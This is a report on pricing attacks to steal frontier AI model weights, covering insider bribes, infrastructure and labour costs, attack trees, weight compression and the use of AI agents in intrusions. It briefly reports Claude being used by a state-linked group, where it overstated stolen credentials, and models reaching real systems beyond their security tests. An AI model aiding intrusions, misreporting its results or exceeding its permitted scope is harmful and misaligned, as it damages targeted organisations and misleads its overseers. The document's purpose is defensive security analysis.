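| 2020 | Tesla employee | None | $1 million promised | Employee reported the offer |
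| 2021–2023 | Wenheng Zhao, US Navy sailor | Exercise plans and radar drawings | $14,866 | 27 months in prison |
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, Google engineer | More than 1,000 confidential files | Job offer at about $14,800 a month, plus bonus and shares | One day under a year in prison |
| 2022–2024 | Korbein Schultz, US Army intelligence analyst | At least 92 sensitive documents | About $42,000 | 84 months in prison |
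| 2024–2025 | Outsourced Coinbase support staff | Data on more than 69,000 customers | $200 a photograph, at least $500,000 in all (alleged) | Dismissals and at least one arrest |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike employee | Pictures of internal screens | $25,000 (hackers' claim) | Dismissal |

In the Tesla case, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian national, offered an employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network, but the money was never paid. It was due only once the software was in place, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Like a broker's advertisement, the offer cost nothing until someone delivered. The department did not name the company, but Fortune (2020) identified it as Tesla and reported that the gang behind the offer hoped to extort $4 million. The employee told the company, which called the FBI, and the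 Department of Justice later announced that Kriuchkov had pleaded guilty.

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, lost customer data through support staff in India who worked for a contractor, TaskUs. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs over the theft. The plaintiffs allege that criminals paid $200 for each photograph of account data and that one employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. At the full rate, she would have made $40,000 that day. Molly White's newsletter reports that the job paid less than $5,000 a year.

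The plaintiffs put the total at $500,000 or more, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*. $500,000 would pay for 2,500 photographs, but the same employee's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. Either many of the photographs showed several customers or the true total was much higher.

The price per person is even less certain, and this case can support estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. TaskUs says that only two of its employees stole data. If those two split $500,000 evenly, each received at least 50 years' salary. The plaintiffs describe a far wider conspiracy, and TaskUs dismissed 226 people at the site. If all of them took part, which is an extreme assumption, the average would be about $2,200, or roughly five months' pay.

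Ding's case is the closest in the table to theft from a frontier AI developer, and it involves no known bribe. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up sent him emails about a post as chief technology officer, with a salary of 100,000 renminbi a month plus a bonus and shares, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The salary alone came to about $178,000 a year. But Ding had begun copying files on May 21, just over three weeks before the first email. Prosecutors said the thefts began while the company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so the recruitment and the thefts may be connected, but the dates do not show that the salary was payment for the files.

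No sale price has emerged either. Ding later founded his own company in China, and his lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The $14,800 a month was a salary, so it does not measure the price of bribing a Google engineer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to a year less one day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according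 to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has put sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The CrowdStrike figure is the weakest in the table. The $25,000 comes from the hackers, who said they had agreed to pay it. CrowdStrike said it had fired an employee who shared pictures of his screen with outsiders, and that nobody had breached its systems. Zhao's and Schultz's totals come from US prosecutors, who traced the payments. The Cold War totals are well documented but cover whole careers. Ames received about $280,000 for each year he spied and Hanssen about $64,000, not adjusted for inflation. More than half of Hanssen's total was money his handlers said they were holding for him in Moscow.

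None of these sums reflects the value of what the person gave away. Coinbase expected the breach to cost it up to $400 million, 800 times the alleged minimum in bribes. Zhao sold plans for a major naval exercise for less than the price of a small car. The sums seem to depend more on what the person earned and what the buyer thought would be enough. Many are also small compared with exploit prices. Schultz received less than half of what the broker Crowdfense offers for a Fortinet firewall exploit, and the Tesla offer, the largest of the recent sums, is twice what Crowdfense offers for a web server exploit.

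### Who is missing from the table

The table includes only people who were caught or who reported the offer. It omits employees who refused a bribe and told nobody, as well as those who took the money undetected, so it cannot show how often people accept. An analyst needs to know that rate at least as much as the usual payment. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

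Some evidence suggests that successful recruiters pay more than those who get caught. A table drawn up in 1993 would have omitted Ames and Hanssen, who received the two largest totals, because neither had been caught. But payments accumulate for as long as a source stays hidden, so early arrests produce small totals even where the yearly rate was generous.

Other evidence suggests lower prices. A source who does not realise they are helping an attacker may accept a token payment and never be noticed by investigators. Recruiters who get caught may also be clumsier and overpay. The judge in Ding's case called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief might have cost a buyer more, or might have been easier to persuade because the risk looked smaller. Nobody can correct the table without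 knowing how many cases are missing and whether their prices were higher or lower.

The people in the table also differ in kind from those an attacker would need at a hardened developer. No one in the table is known to have had access to a frontier model's weights. Payments to military clerks and support agents are useful evidence of how little money can be enough, but they are little help in estimating the price of a senior researcher.

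### The rest of the bill

Besides paying the bribe, the attacker has to find people with the right access, cover the cost of approaches that fail, and manage the source for as long as the operation lasts. Even the short Tesla operation took six weeks, a trip from Russia and repeated meetings in Nevada, and it ended with the recruiter in custody. In the Coinbase case, the attackers approached a number of support agents "looking for a weak link", as the company's chief executive put it in a video transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller.

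A simple formula shows how these costs add up:

C = B + H + a/p + rL(1 − p)/p

Here C is the expected cost of obtaining one willing source, B is the bribe, and H is the cost of handling the source afterwards. Finding and approaching one candidate costs a, and the candidate accepts with probability p. A candidate who refuses will report the approach with probability r, and each report costs the attacker L in lost staff, cover and tools. The attacker makes an average of 1/p approaches to obtain one source, including an average of (1 − p)/p that end in refusal.

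Suppose the bribe is $1 million, handling costs $100,000, each approach costs $50,000 and one candidate in ten accepts. Suppose also that 30 percent of those who refuse report the approach, and that each report costs the attacker $500,000. Approaches then add $500,000 and reports add $1.35 million, for a total of $2.95 million, about a third of which is the bribe. If only one candidate in twenty accepts the same bribe, the total rises to $4.95 million.

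These inputs are invented, and the formula favors the attacker because it assumes the operation continues after someone reports it, when in practice the first report may end it. With the same figures, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is only 27 percent, and it falls to 15 percent if one approach in twenty is accepted. A workforce that reports approaches quickly therefore protects a developer more than the size of any particular bribe would suggest.

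Rewards for information have the same effect. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. The plaintiffs say the bribed staff received at least one-fortieth of that amount, so anyone who knew about the scheme could in principle earn far more by reporting it than by joining it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025), the company's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India in December 2025.

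### Deceived, threatened and planted sources

RAND thinks that people without experience of espionage overestimate the difficulty and risk of recruiting an insider. They picture a foreign agent who has to win over a loyal employee and will be exposed if the employee reports the conversation. In practice, the recruiter can pose as someone else and give a false purpose chosen to suit the employee's beliefs. The employee may not see the payment as a bribe.

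The Zhao case fits this account. According to US prosecutors, the Chinese intelligence officer who paid him had posed as a maritime economic researcher. That may help explain why the sum was so small, although Zhao plainly knew he was selling military information.

In the formula, a false identity lowers both the bribe and the loss from a report, since the report points to the wrong party. If the loss in the example falls from $500,000 to $50,000, the total drops from $2.95 million to about $1.74 million before any saving on the bribe. But a report still alerts the developer, which can tighten access whoever it believes is behind the approach. Deception also works better for small favours than for large ones, because someone who works with model weights knows what it means to copy them, whatever the story. A colleague scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at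 the office. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding had asked for this, and the indictment mentions no payment.

A source may spy out of conviction, without being paid. RAND cites Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America and who spied for it inside US intelligence for well over a decade. An attacker can also use threats, and RAND points out that even minor criminals can make serious ones. In both cases the attacker pays the source almost nothing, and nearly all of the cost lies in search, handling and the risk of exposure.

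An attacker can also plant a candidate by training somebody before they apply for a job and helping them become a strong applicant. RAND considers this much more expensive than recruiting an existing employee, but more likely to provide reliable and extensive access. Many employers select on similar criteria, so the attacker can reuse most of the preparation for other targets. If preparing a candidate costs $3 million and the same preparation suits six developers, the cost is $500,000 for each possible target. A state that already has such people working in the field has an even lower marginal cost, and the developer pays their salaries.

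RAND also counts pressure on the whole organisation as human intelligence. For example, an investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access. The investment may keep its value or even make a profit, so counting the whole sum as a cost would overstate the price.

### Few people and shared approval

Limiting access makes a willing source harder to find. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, doubted that the head of any frontier developer has 50 employees they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even if one did, and gave all 50 full access, the chance that none of them would steal the weights would be 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one would is almost two-thirds.

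The same arithmetic shows what a developer gains by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights:

| People with access | Chance that at least one would help a thief | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

Cutting access from 50 people to ten, and requiring two of them to act together, reduces the chance from 64 percent to 1.6 percent. The attacker also has to find both willing people and get them to cooperate, and each additional person approached might report it. But the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and two friends who share a grievance or an ideology are more likely to act together than the table implies. Requiring a second approver also adds almost no protection if that person approves every request without checking it.

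The 98 percent is also fixed, but willingness presumably depends on the offer. An analyst would need to know how many of the 50 would help for $100,000 and how many more would for $10 million, and no case in the first table provides that information.

Limits on copying also change the form of the payment. Under the monthly allowance in RAND's SL3 example, ten bribed researchers would need more than eight years to remove a terabyte. The attacker would have to keep all ten willing and undiscovered for that long, so the payments would be more like salaries than one-time bribes. The limit does not matter if the target is a short training recipe, which an insider could pass on in a single conversation.

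Monitoring should raise an employee's price by raising their risk, but only if it detects theft quickly. Ding took files that Google had restricted to staff who needed them for their work. Google also logged network activity and used software to detect unusual transfers. He still uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023, and Google found those uploads only at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first. It had noticed a later batch within days. Before adding a large premium for a developer's monitoring, an analyst should ask how quickly it has caught people in tests.

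### High pay

Frontier developers pay many of their technical staff very well, partly in shares that could rise in value. These employees should cost more to bribe because they have more to lose. Suppose an employee would forfeit $10 million in future pay and shares if caught, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of being caught. The expected loss is $3 million, so a smaller bribe would not cover the financial risk, let alone prison and conscience. A support agent who earns $5,000 a year and risks ten years' pay at the same odds has an expected loss of $15,000.

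High pay has this effect only if the employee expects to get caught. At a 3 percent chance of discovery, the well-paid employee's expected loss falls to $300,000, less than the price of many exploits. Pay and monitoring therefore multiply each other's effect, so a developer that grants generous shares but monitors its staff poorly gets little protection from the shares. Shares an employee has already sold give no protection, because a later scandal cannot reduce the money the employee received for them.

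The opposing view is that high pay mainly changes an employee's motive for spying. An employee who already has millions may have no interest in a bribe, but may still want recognition, revenge, a company of their own or a different future for AI. Ding already had a job at Google, and most of what the indictment describes after the first thefts concerns his plans to run a business. Hanssen said he spied purely for money, although people who knew him suggested other reasons. High pay also gives no protection against threats to an employee's family.

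High pay doesn't reliably remove the financial motive to betray an employer either. Prosecutors charged Wu Jian, a former employee of the hedge fund Two Sigma, with manipulating at least 14 of its investment models, causing $165 million in harm to clients. He received about $23 million for 2022, according to Caixin Global (2025). The case is poor evidence about the price of a bribe, because nobody bribed Wu and the alleged fraud had itself inflated his pay.

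Each view can be right about some employees. High pay and a real risk of discovery raise the minimum bribe for employees who would act for money, probably into the millions at a hardened developer. Employees who would act for other reasons may need no bribe, whatever their salary, so an average over the whole staff would be inaccurate for both groups.

The average also obscures the lower-paid people an attacker would look at first. Fortune (2025) described outsourcing companies as a weak link in technology firms' security, and Coinbase's chief security officer told the magazine that all the compromised agents worked in India. A developer may pay its researchers millions while contractors, or staff at its cloud provider, earn ordinary wages. If one of these lower-paid workers has enough access to complete a step, the estimate should use that person's salary.

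## Pricing infrastructure and operator time

Cost estimates often leave out the attackers' infrastructure and the time of the people who run the operation. Infrastructure includes servers, tools, equipment and false identities, and most of it is so cheap that leaving it out barely changes the total. Operator time can cost millions of dollars, and the figure depends heavily on the wage the analyst assumes.

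### What attackers can rent or buy

| Item | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cable with a hidden remote-control chip | $180 | Cited in 2024 |
| Criminal phishing service | $400 a month | Cited in 2024 |
| Conti crime group's security and antivirus tools | Several thousand dollars a month | 2020–2022 |
| GrayKey phone-unlocking box, 300 unlocks | $15,000 | 2018 |
| GrayKey phone-unlocking box, unlimited | $30,000 | 2018 |
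| FinSpy spyware, full set of tools | About $1.8 million | 2014 |

The cable and the phishing service are RAND's examples. The Conti figure comes from Krebs on Security (2022). *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the prices for GrayKey and FinSpy, which are sold to police and governments.

An ordinary rented server costs from a few dollars to a few hundred dollars a month. Over two years, fifty servers at $100 a month each, the phishing service at $400 a month, other tools at $5,000 a month, and $5,000 of cables and laboratory equipment would cost about $255,000, roughly half of what the broker Crowdfense offers for a single web server exploit. Even if the true cost were twice that, the total for a multimillion-dollar operation would change little.

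Some cheap tools are also of little use against a hardened developer. According to RAND, the $400 service can get past multifactor authentication, the extra login check that most companies require, often a code sent to a phone. But RAND's SL2 already calls for physical security keys, which resist this kind of phishing. An analyst who includes the service when pricing an attack on an SL3 developer is therefore probably counting a step that would fail.

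Conti's spending suggests that tools are a small part of a large criminal group's costs too. A Ukrainian researcher leaked the group's internal chats in February 2022, and Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used them in *Money Over Morals* to trace its Bitcoin payments. They found payments of $21.9 million to addresses that staff used for salaries, $3.8 million to addresses used for reimbursements, mostly for tools and services, and $5.4 million to addresses used for both. Reimbursements were therefore between 12 and 30 percent of the expenses they identified. The true share may be higher, because the leaders could have paid large bills directly without discussing them in the chats.

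### The expensive parts of infrastructure

Conti's infrastructure was cheap partly because the group did little to hide. Its members moved $4.3 million through Gemini and $2.9 million through Binance, two cryptocurrency exchanges that check their customers' identities. In May 2022 the US State Department offered $10 million for information on the group's members, and in February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven named people. Criminals beyond the reach of Western police may accept that risk. An intelligence service that wants to deny involvement needs servers, companies, bank accounts and identities that investigators cannot trace back to it.

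Covers such as front companies have no published price, and most of their cost is labour. If two people spend three years giving a front company a believable history, at $100,000 a year each, their labour costs $600,000 before anyone uses the cover. Reusing it for other operations would spread the cost, but discovery of one operation could then expose the rest.

The attacker may also need a test copy of the target's systems, because an exploit that crashes a real server can alert the developer. Renting a copy of an ordinary cloud service costs little. A small cluster of AI accelerators costs far more, but the attacker can sell the machines afterwards, so the hardware cost is the purchase price minus the resale price. If the hardware costs $1 million and sells for $600,000 a year later, the test copy costs $400,000 plus the labour of running it.

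Some parts of a developer's defences are not for sale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, keeps a staging environment with exactly the same detection systems and defences as its live systems. To build an equally good copy, an outsider would first have to learn how the organisation had configured its defences, which might itself require an intrusion or a human source. An attacker can instead work from a rough copy and accept a greater chance of failure, so the analyst should state how accurate a copy the estimate assumes.

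Compromising a supplier can cost an attacker very little, or more than everything else combined. The attackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and air conditioning contractor, then used that company's access to Target's network. At the other extreme, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. RAND considers planting a flaw in widely used infrastructure extremely difficult for anyone except a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies.

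The analyst has to price breaking into a supplier as a separate intrusion, with its own exploits, human sources and labour. This route should save little if the developer holds its suppliers to its own standard of security, as SL3 requires. Otherwise it may be the cheapest route.

### People, years and pay

The formula for labour is simple:

labour cost = people × years × cost per person-year

Ten people working for two years supply 20 person-years of labor, which costs $500,000 at $25,000 per person-year and $6 million at $300,000. Each rate is plausible for some attackers, so an analyst who reports only the total hides the assumed rate, which can change the total by a factor of twelve.

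The low rate is close to what Conti paid. In one of the leaked chats, a manager known as "mango" reported a monthly payroll of $146,294 for 81 people in five teams to the group's leader, an average of about $1,800 a month or $21,700 a year. The 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to learn how it works, averaged about $17,500 a year. Krebs on Security found that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. These were good wages locally, since an average Russian household had about $540 a month, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*.

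Evidence on better-paid workers is thinner. In 2014 the spyware company Hacking Team had a consulting agreement with a Singapore exploit developer for about $60,000 a year, which may have been a retainer for part of his time. Hacking Team paid Vitaliy Toropov $124,000 in total for three Flash exploits, which he may also have sold to other buyers. US government specialists at grades 13 to 15 in Washington earned roughly $120,000 to $195,000 on the 2025 general pay scale.

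| Basis for the wage | Cost per person-year | 20 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Conti reverse engineers, average | $17,500 | $350,000 |
| Conti, all five teams, average | $21,700 | $430,000 |
| Hacking Team's consultant, 2014 | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| US government specialists, 2025 | $120,000–195,000 | $2.4–3.9 million |
| Highly paid specialist (assumed) | $300,000 | $6 million |

Employers also pay for offices, pensions, training and security vetting, which could plausibly add 50% to the cost of a salary. This would bring the total cost at the upper government salary to about $290,000. The $300,000 rate is therefore a reasonable guess for both the full cost of a senior specialist in a rich country's intelligence service and the pay of a private expert.

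### Why Conti's average is too low

Conti's payroll is the best public record of what a criminal hacking group paid its staff, but it is an uncertain guide to the cost of attacking a hardened developer, because much of the work of breaking into companies fell to affiliates, who received a share of each ransom instead of a salary. Gray and colleagues found 17 payment addresses from which the money was immediately divided in fixed proportions. The most common split left Conti's core group with 20 percent and presumably gave the affiliate 80 percent. At that rate, an affiliate would earn $800,000 from a $1 million ransom, or about 37 years' pay at the payroll average.

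Some insiders also earned far more than the average. Addresses that appeared to belong to a manager called "tramp" received $1.2 million, and those of "baget", a developer, received $400,000. Gray and colleagues warn that these totals are incomplete. A hundred employees at $2,000 a month would have cost $4 million over the 20 months of chats, whereas salary addresses received $21.9 million. Some of that money may have come from other sources, but a few highly paid people probably account for much of the difference.

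The group also struggled to attract experienced criminals at these rates. People on underground forums mocked its offer of $2,000, according to it-sa 365 (2022). Conti recruited on ordinary job sites too, and some employees did not know what their employer did. A programmer who thinks the job is legal will accept ordinary pay, but an attacker cannot easily use such people for the most sensitive parts of an operation.

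Paying a higher wage can lower the total labor cost. An expert at $300,000 costs as much as twelve ordinary operators at $25,000, so the expert is cheaper if those twelve could not do the same work in the same time. They might never manage to develop a novel exploit against a well-defended system. The person-years and the wage therefore have to describe the same people. An analyst who takes the person-years from an elite team and the wages from Conti will get a total that no real attacker could achieve.

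To avoid counting labour twice, the analyst should leave out the developers of purchased exploits, and any recruiters whose time is already included in the cost of handling a human source.

### The defender sets the duration

Much of an operation's length depends on the target, however many people the attacker hires. Limits on how much data can leave a developer's systems force the attacker to copy slowly. Each extra day adds wages and gives the developer another chance to notice.

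The extra chance of detection can matter much more than the wages. Suppose copying takes 120 days and the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing on any given day. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99 to the 120th power, or about 30 percent, so the operation fails about seven times out of ten. A ten-person team at $300,000 a year each costs about $1 million over those 120 days, a modest share of a $6 million labour bill.

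Research on compression has changed how infrastructure and operator time are priced. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a thief could shrink model weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. In the paper's model of a theft, this cut the transfer time from months to days.

With a sixteenfold reduction, the 120 days in the example become 7.5, and the chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 93 percent. If the whole operation originally took 20 person-years, the labour cost falls only from $6 million to about $5.1 million. But if every failure meant starting again at the same cost, the expected labour cost of a successful theft would fall from $20 million to $5.5 million. An estimate that counted only wages would miss most of this drop because it would leave out the higher chance of success.

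The finding also weakens limits that developers may have set with larger files in mind. In RAND's SL3 example, monthly allowances on fifty accounts mean that stealing a one-terabyte model takes 20 months. A copy compressed to one-sixteenth of that size would need slightly more than one month's allowance, and a copy compressed to one-hundredth would need only a fifth of one. Compression saves the attacker less time if the developer already stores a compressed version, as many do when they run models for customers.

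The modelled times leave out everything an attacker must do to get inside and reach unencrypted weights, because Brown and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already done so. They also assumed a fixed daily chance of detection, but a real security team might notice a new pattern on the first day or stop noticing it after a month. Their main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model, although their measurements suggested that larger models might compress even better. The attacker would also have to pay for some further training to restore the model's performance, but this would cost much less than training it from scratch.

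Developers can respond by tightening the limits or by improving detection. In the example, cutting the permitted output to one-sixteenth would restore the original 120 days, but it might disrupt the developer's service. Raising the daily chance of detection from 1 percent to 10 percent would reduce the attacker's chance of finishing in 7.5 days from 93 to 45 percent. Brown and colleagues favoured a cheap hidden mark in the weights, which helps the owner prove where a stolen model came from. The mark adds to the thief's risk after the theft but does not slow the copying.

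### AI agents in place of operators

AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own, could greatly reduce the number of people in the formula. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in a campaign against about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions.

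Taken literally, that estimate would reduce 20 person-years to between two and four, and labour costs from $6 million to between $600,000 and $1.2 million. But it describes a share of the campaign's work, and a model may handle thousands of quick actions while people spend months choosing targets and preparing tools. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts. The attacker would have avoided that risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

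In *The agentic shift*, the consultancy Control Risks expects the marginal cost of running campaigns to approach zero. That is plausible for routine operator work but less so for a whole attack on a hardened developer, because an agent does not remove the cost of recruiting an insider, buying accelerators for a test copy or maintaining a front company for years.

AISI's tests give a better idea of what an agent costs per task. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model attempts a complete intrusion. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to MindStudio, a software company. MindStudio also reported that, in a separate exercise, GPT-5.5 spent less than 11 minutes and $1.73 solving a reverse-engineering problem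 that would have taken an expert about 12 hours. At $150 an hour ($300,000 spread over 2,000 hours), the expert's time would have cost $1,800.

The cost per attempt on the range is less certain. In a study of other cyber tasks, AISI limited runs to 50 million tokens and reported that they cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The range allowed 100 million tokens. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, an average attempt would cost about $20, and each success by Claude Mythos would cost about $67. The expert's 20 hours would cost $3,000. Newer or larger models may cost much more per token, but an attempt would have to cost more than $900 for the expert to be cheaper.

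Harder tasks could narrow the gap. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, going from 30 to 50 percent would require sixteen times the budget. On a test range, repeating small attempts until one succeeded would be cheaper. But a real developer may notice a failed attempt and close the route, so an attacker may have to pay for the larger budget.

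These ranges had no active defenders, and AISI wrote that it could not tell how the results would carry over to "defended, real-world systems" (quoted in Crosley, *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*). Models have improved since those tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result makes it harder to argue that agents succeed only where someone has planted a flaw, but it does not show how often a security team would have caught them.

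### Agents against defended organisations

Evidence from organisations with working defences is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. When AISI had several models examine the staging copy of its systems, every model found flaws worth fixing, although an authorised search for weaknesses is easier than a secret theft. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most used basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A hardened developer should already have closed such openings.

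By November, attackers were using agents widely, and the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Attackers paired freely available tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. They reportedly used one such tool in a breach at the European Commission in October.

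The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. This is good evidence that labour has become cheaper for attacks on poorly defended organisations. It is much weaker evidence about a developer at SL3 or SL4, whose defences should stop most of what the NCSC described.

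Against a hardened target, replacing human operators with AI agents can raise the attacker's expected cost if the agents are easier to detect. Suppose a human team costs $6 million and faces a 1 percent daily chance of detection over 30 days, while agents cut the labour cost to $1 million but raise the daily chance to 3 percent. The team then has a 74 percent chance of staying hidden for all 30 days, and the agents have a 40 percent chance. Suppose also that detection forces the attacker to buy everything again. If exploits and other items cost $2 million, the expected cost of a success is about $11 million with the team and $7.5 million with the agents. If they cost $10 million, it is about $22 million with the team and $27 million with the agents.

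The second result would reverse if the agents were no easier to detect than the human team. A success would then cost about $15 million, even with the $10 million of other items. An estimate made at the end of 2026 should therefore price the labour both with and without agents, using a separate detection rate for each.

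## Adding up the components and measuring the uncertainty

Once an analyst has prices for exploits, human sources, infrastructure and labour, they must decide which of them belong in the total. The usual tool is an attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explained for programmers. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then divides each of these further until every branch ends in a step with a price. The analyst then works back up the tree to price the goal, adding the costs of steps that are all required and taking the cheapest option where any one would do.

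In Schneier's example, a thief wants to open a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the thief would switch to threats, which cost $60,000. Raising the cost of the bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of opening the safe by only $40,000.

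The same thing happens with a developer. The two routes below are invented, with prices loosely based on those in earlier sections.

| Item | Exploit route | Contractor route |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | $1.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Human source | None | $0.3 million |
| Operator time | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $4.1 million | $1 million |

An analyst who prices only the exploit route, perhaps because it looks like the work of a serious attacker, overstates the cost fourfold. If the developer makes the exploit route $2 million more expensive, the true cost stays at $1 million. Removing the contractor's access would raise it to $4.1 million.

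A tree can give a total that is too high or too low. The total is too high if the analyst forgets a cheap route, so Schneier advises handing the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Taking the minimum of many rough estimates can make the total too low, because the lowest is often an underestimate. If ten routes each really cost $5 million, and every estimate is equally likely to be half or double that, the lowest estimate will almost always be $2.5 million.

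### Shared tools and changes of route

The two rules give the wrong total when one purchase serves two steps. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small example in which an attacker has to complete two tasks. The attacker can do the first with tool *a*, which costs 3, or tool *b*, which costs 2, and the second with tool *b* or tool *c*, which costs 4. The rules count the price of *b* once for each task, for a total of 4, but the attacker buys *b* only once and pays 2.

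The rules can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong tools, which is harder to spot than double counting. Suppose each of two layers of defence has its own $1 million exploit, and a $1.5 million exploit against the operating system they share would open both. An analyst who prices each layer separately would choose the $1 million exploit for each, because it is cheaper than the shared one, and would estimate a total of $2 million instead of $1.5 million.

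In a small tree, the analyst can list every complete route and count each item once. The number of combinations grows so quickly that this soon becomes impractical. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every large tree. Their method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no choices about each step that merges identical parts, and then finds the cheapest path through it. The diagram is usually compact, but in the worst case it grows exponentially.

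*Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (Lenin, 2015) describes a shortcut in which the analyst divides the price of a shared step by the number of places where it appears, then applies the ordinary rules. In the example, *b* would count as 1 in each task, which gives the correct total of 2. In other trees the result can be too low but never too high. This is the safer error for a defender, because an attack that is unprofitable at the reduced price is also unprofitable at the real one.

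Using a tree also means assuming that the attacker chooses a route and sticks to it. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who sees whether each attempt works and can switch to any other open step. The number of possible plans is enormous, but the paper proves that, for a broad class of networks, the best plan is always to try the available step with the highest score. Each step's score depends on its own history of failures and what it leads to, and a computer can find the scores without listing all the plans.

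In one of their examples, an analyst who prices routes separately misses the attacker's best option. The attacker can take a slow route that is certain to succeed and lasts 2.5 units of time, or spend one unit on an entry step that allows twenty quick attempts, each taking a tenth of a unit and having a 10 percent chance of success. If each quick attempt is treated as a separate route with its own entry step, they all look worse than the slow route. But the attacker has to complete the entry step only once. The model's measure of value falls as the attack takes longer, and on that measure the quick attempts after a single entry score 0.177, against 0.082 for the slow route.

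### The price as a measure of security

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed judging software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already rated codes this way, by estimating what an opponent would have to spend using the best known techniques. The measure takes the cheapest route and includes the expected cost of failure. The word "anyone" makes it demanding, because it includes attackers who already own most of what they need.

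Schechter wanted to use rewards to measure the cost of breaking a product. If a company offers $50,000 for a working exploit and somebody delivers one, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same sum, so breaking the product costs at most $50,000. To set a lower limit, the maker offers a reward for every new flaw, fixes each one and waits until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

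The lower limit holds only if the finder has no better offer. For an iPhone chain, Crowdfense offers more than twice Apple's top award, so a lack of reports at Apple's price would not show that none exists. The method is also hard to extend from a product to a company. Testers can look for flaws in a developer's software, but the developer is unlikely to invite the public to bribe its staff or plant a job applicant. A reward would therefore set a lower limit on the cost of some routes but leave the cheapest one untested.

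Schechter gives the example of a system that costs $1,000 to break, which he considers strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. In a footnote, he adds that this assumes the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A set of exploits that works against several AI developers would violate that assumption.

### Paying for failure

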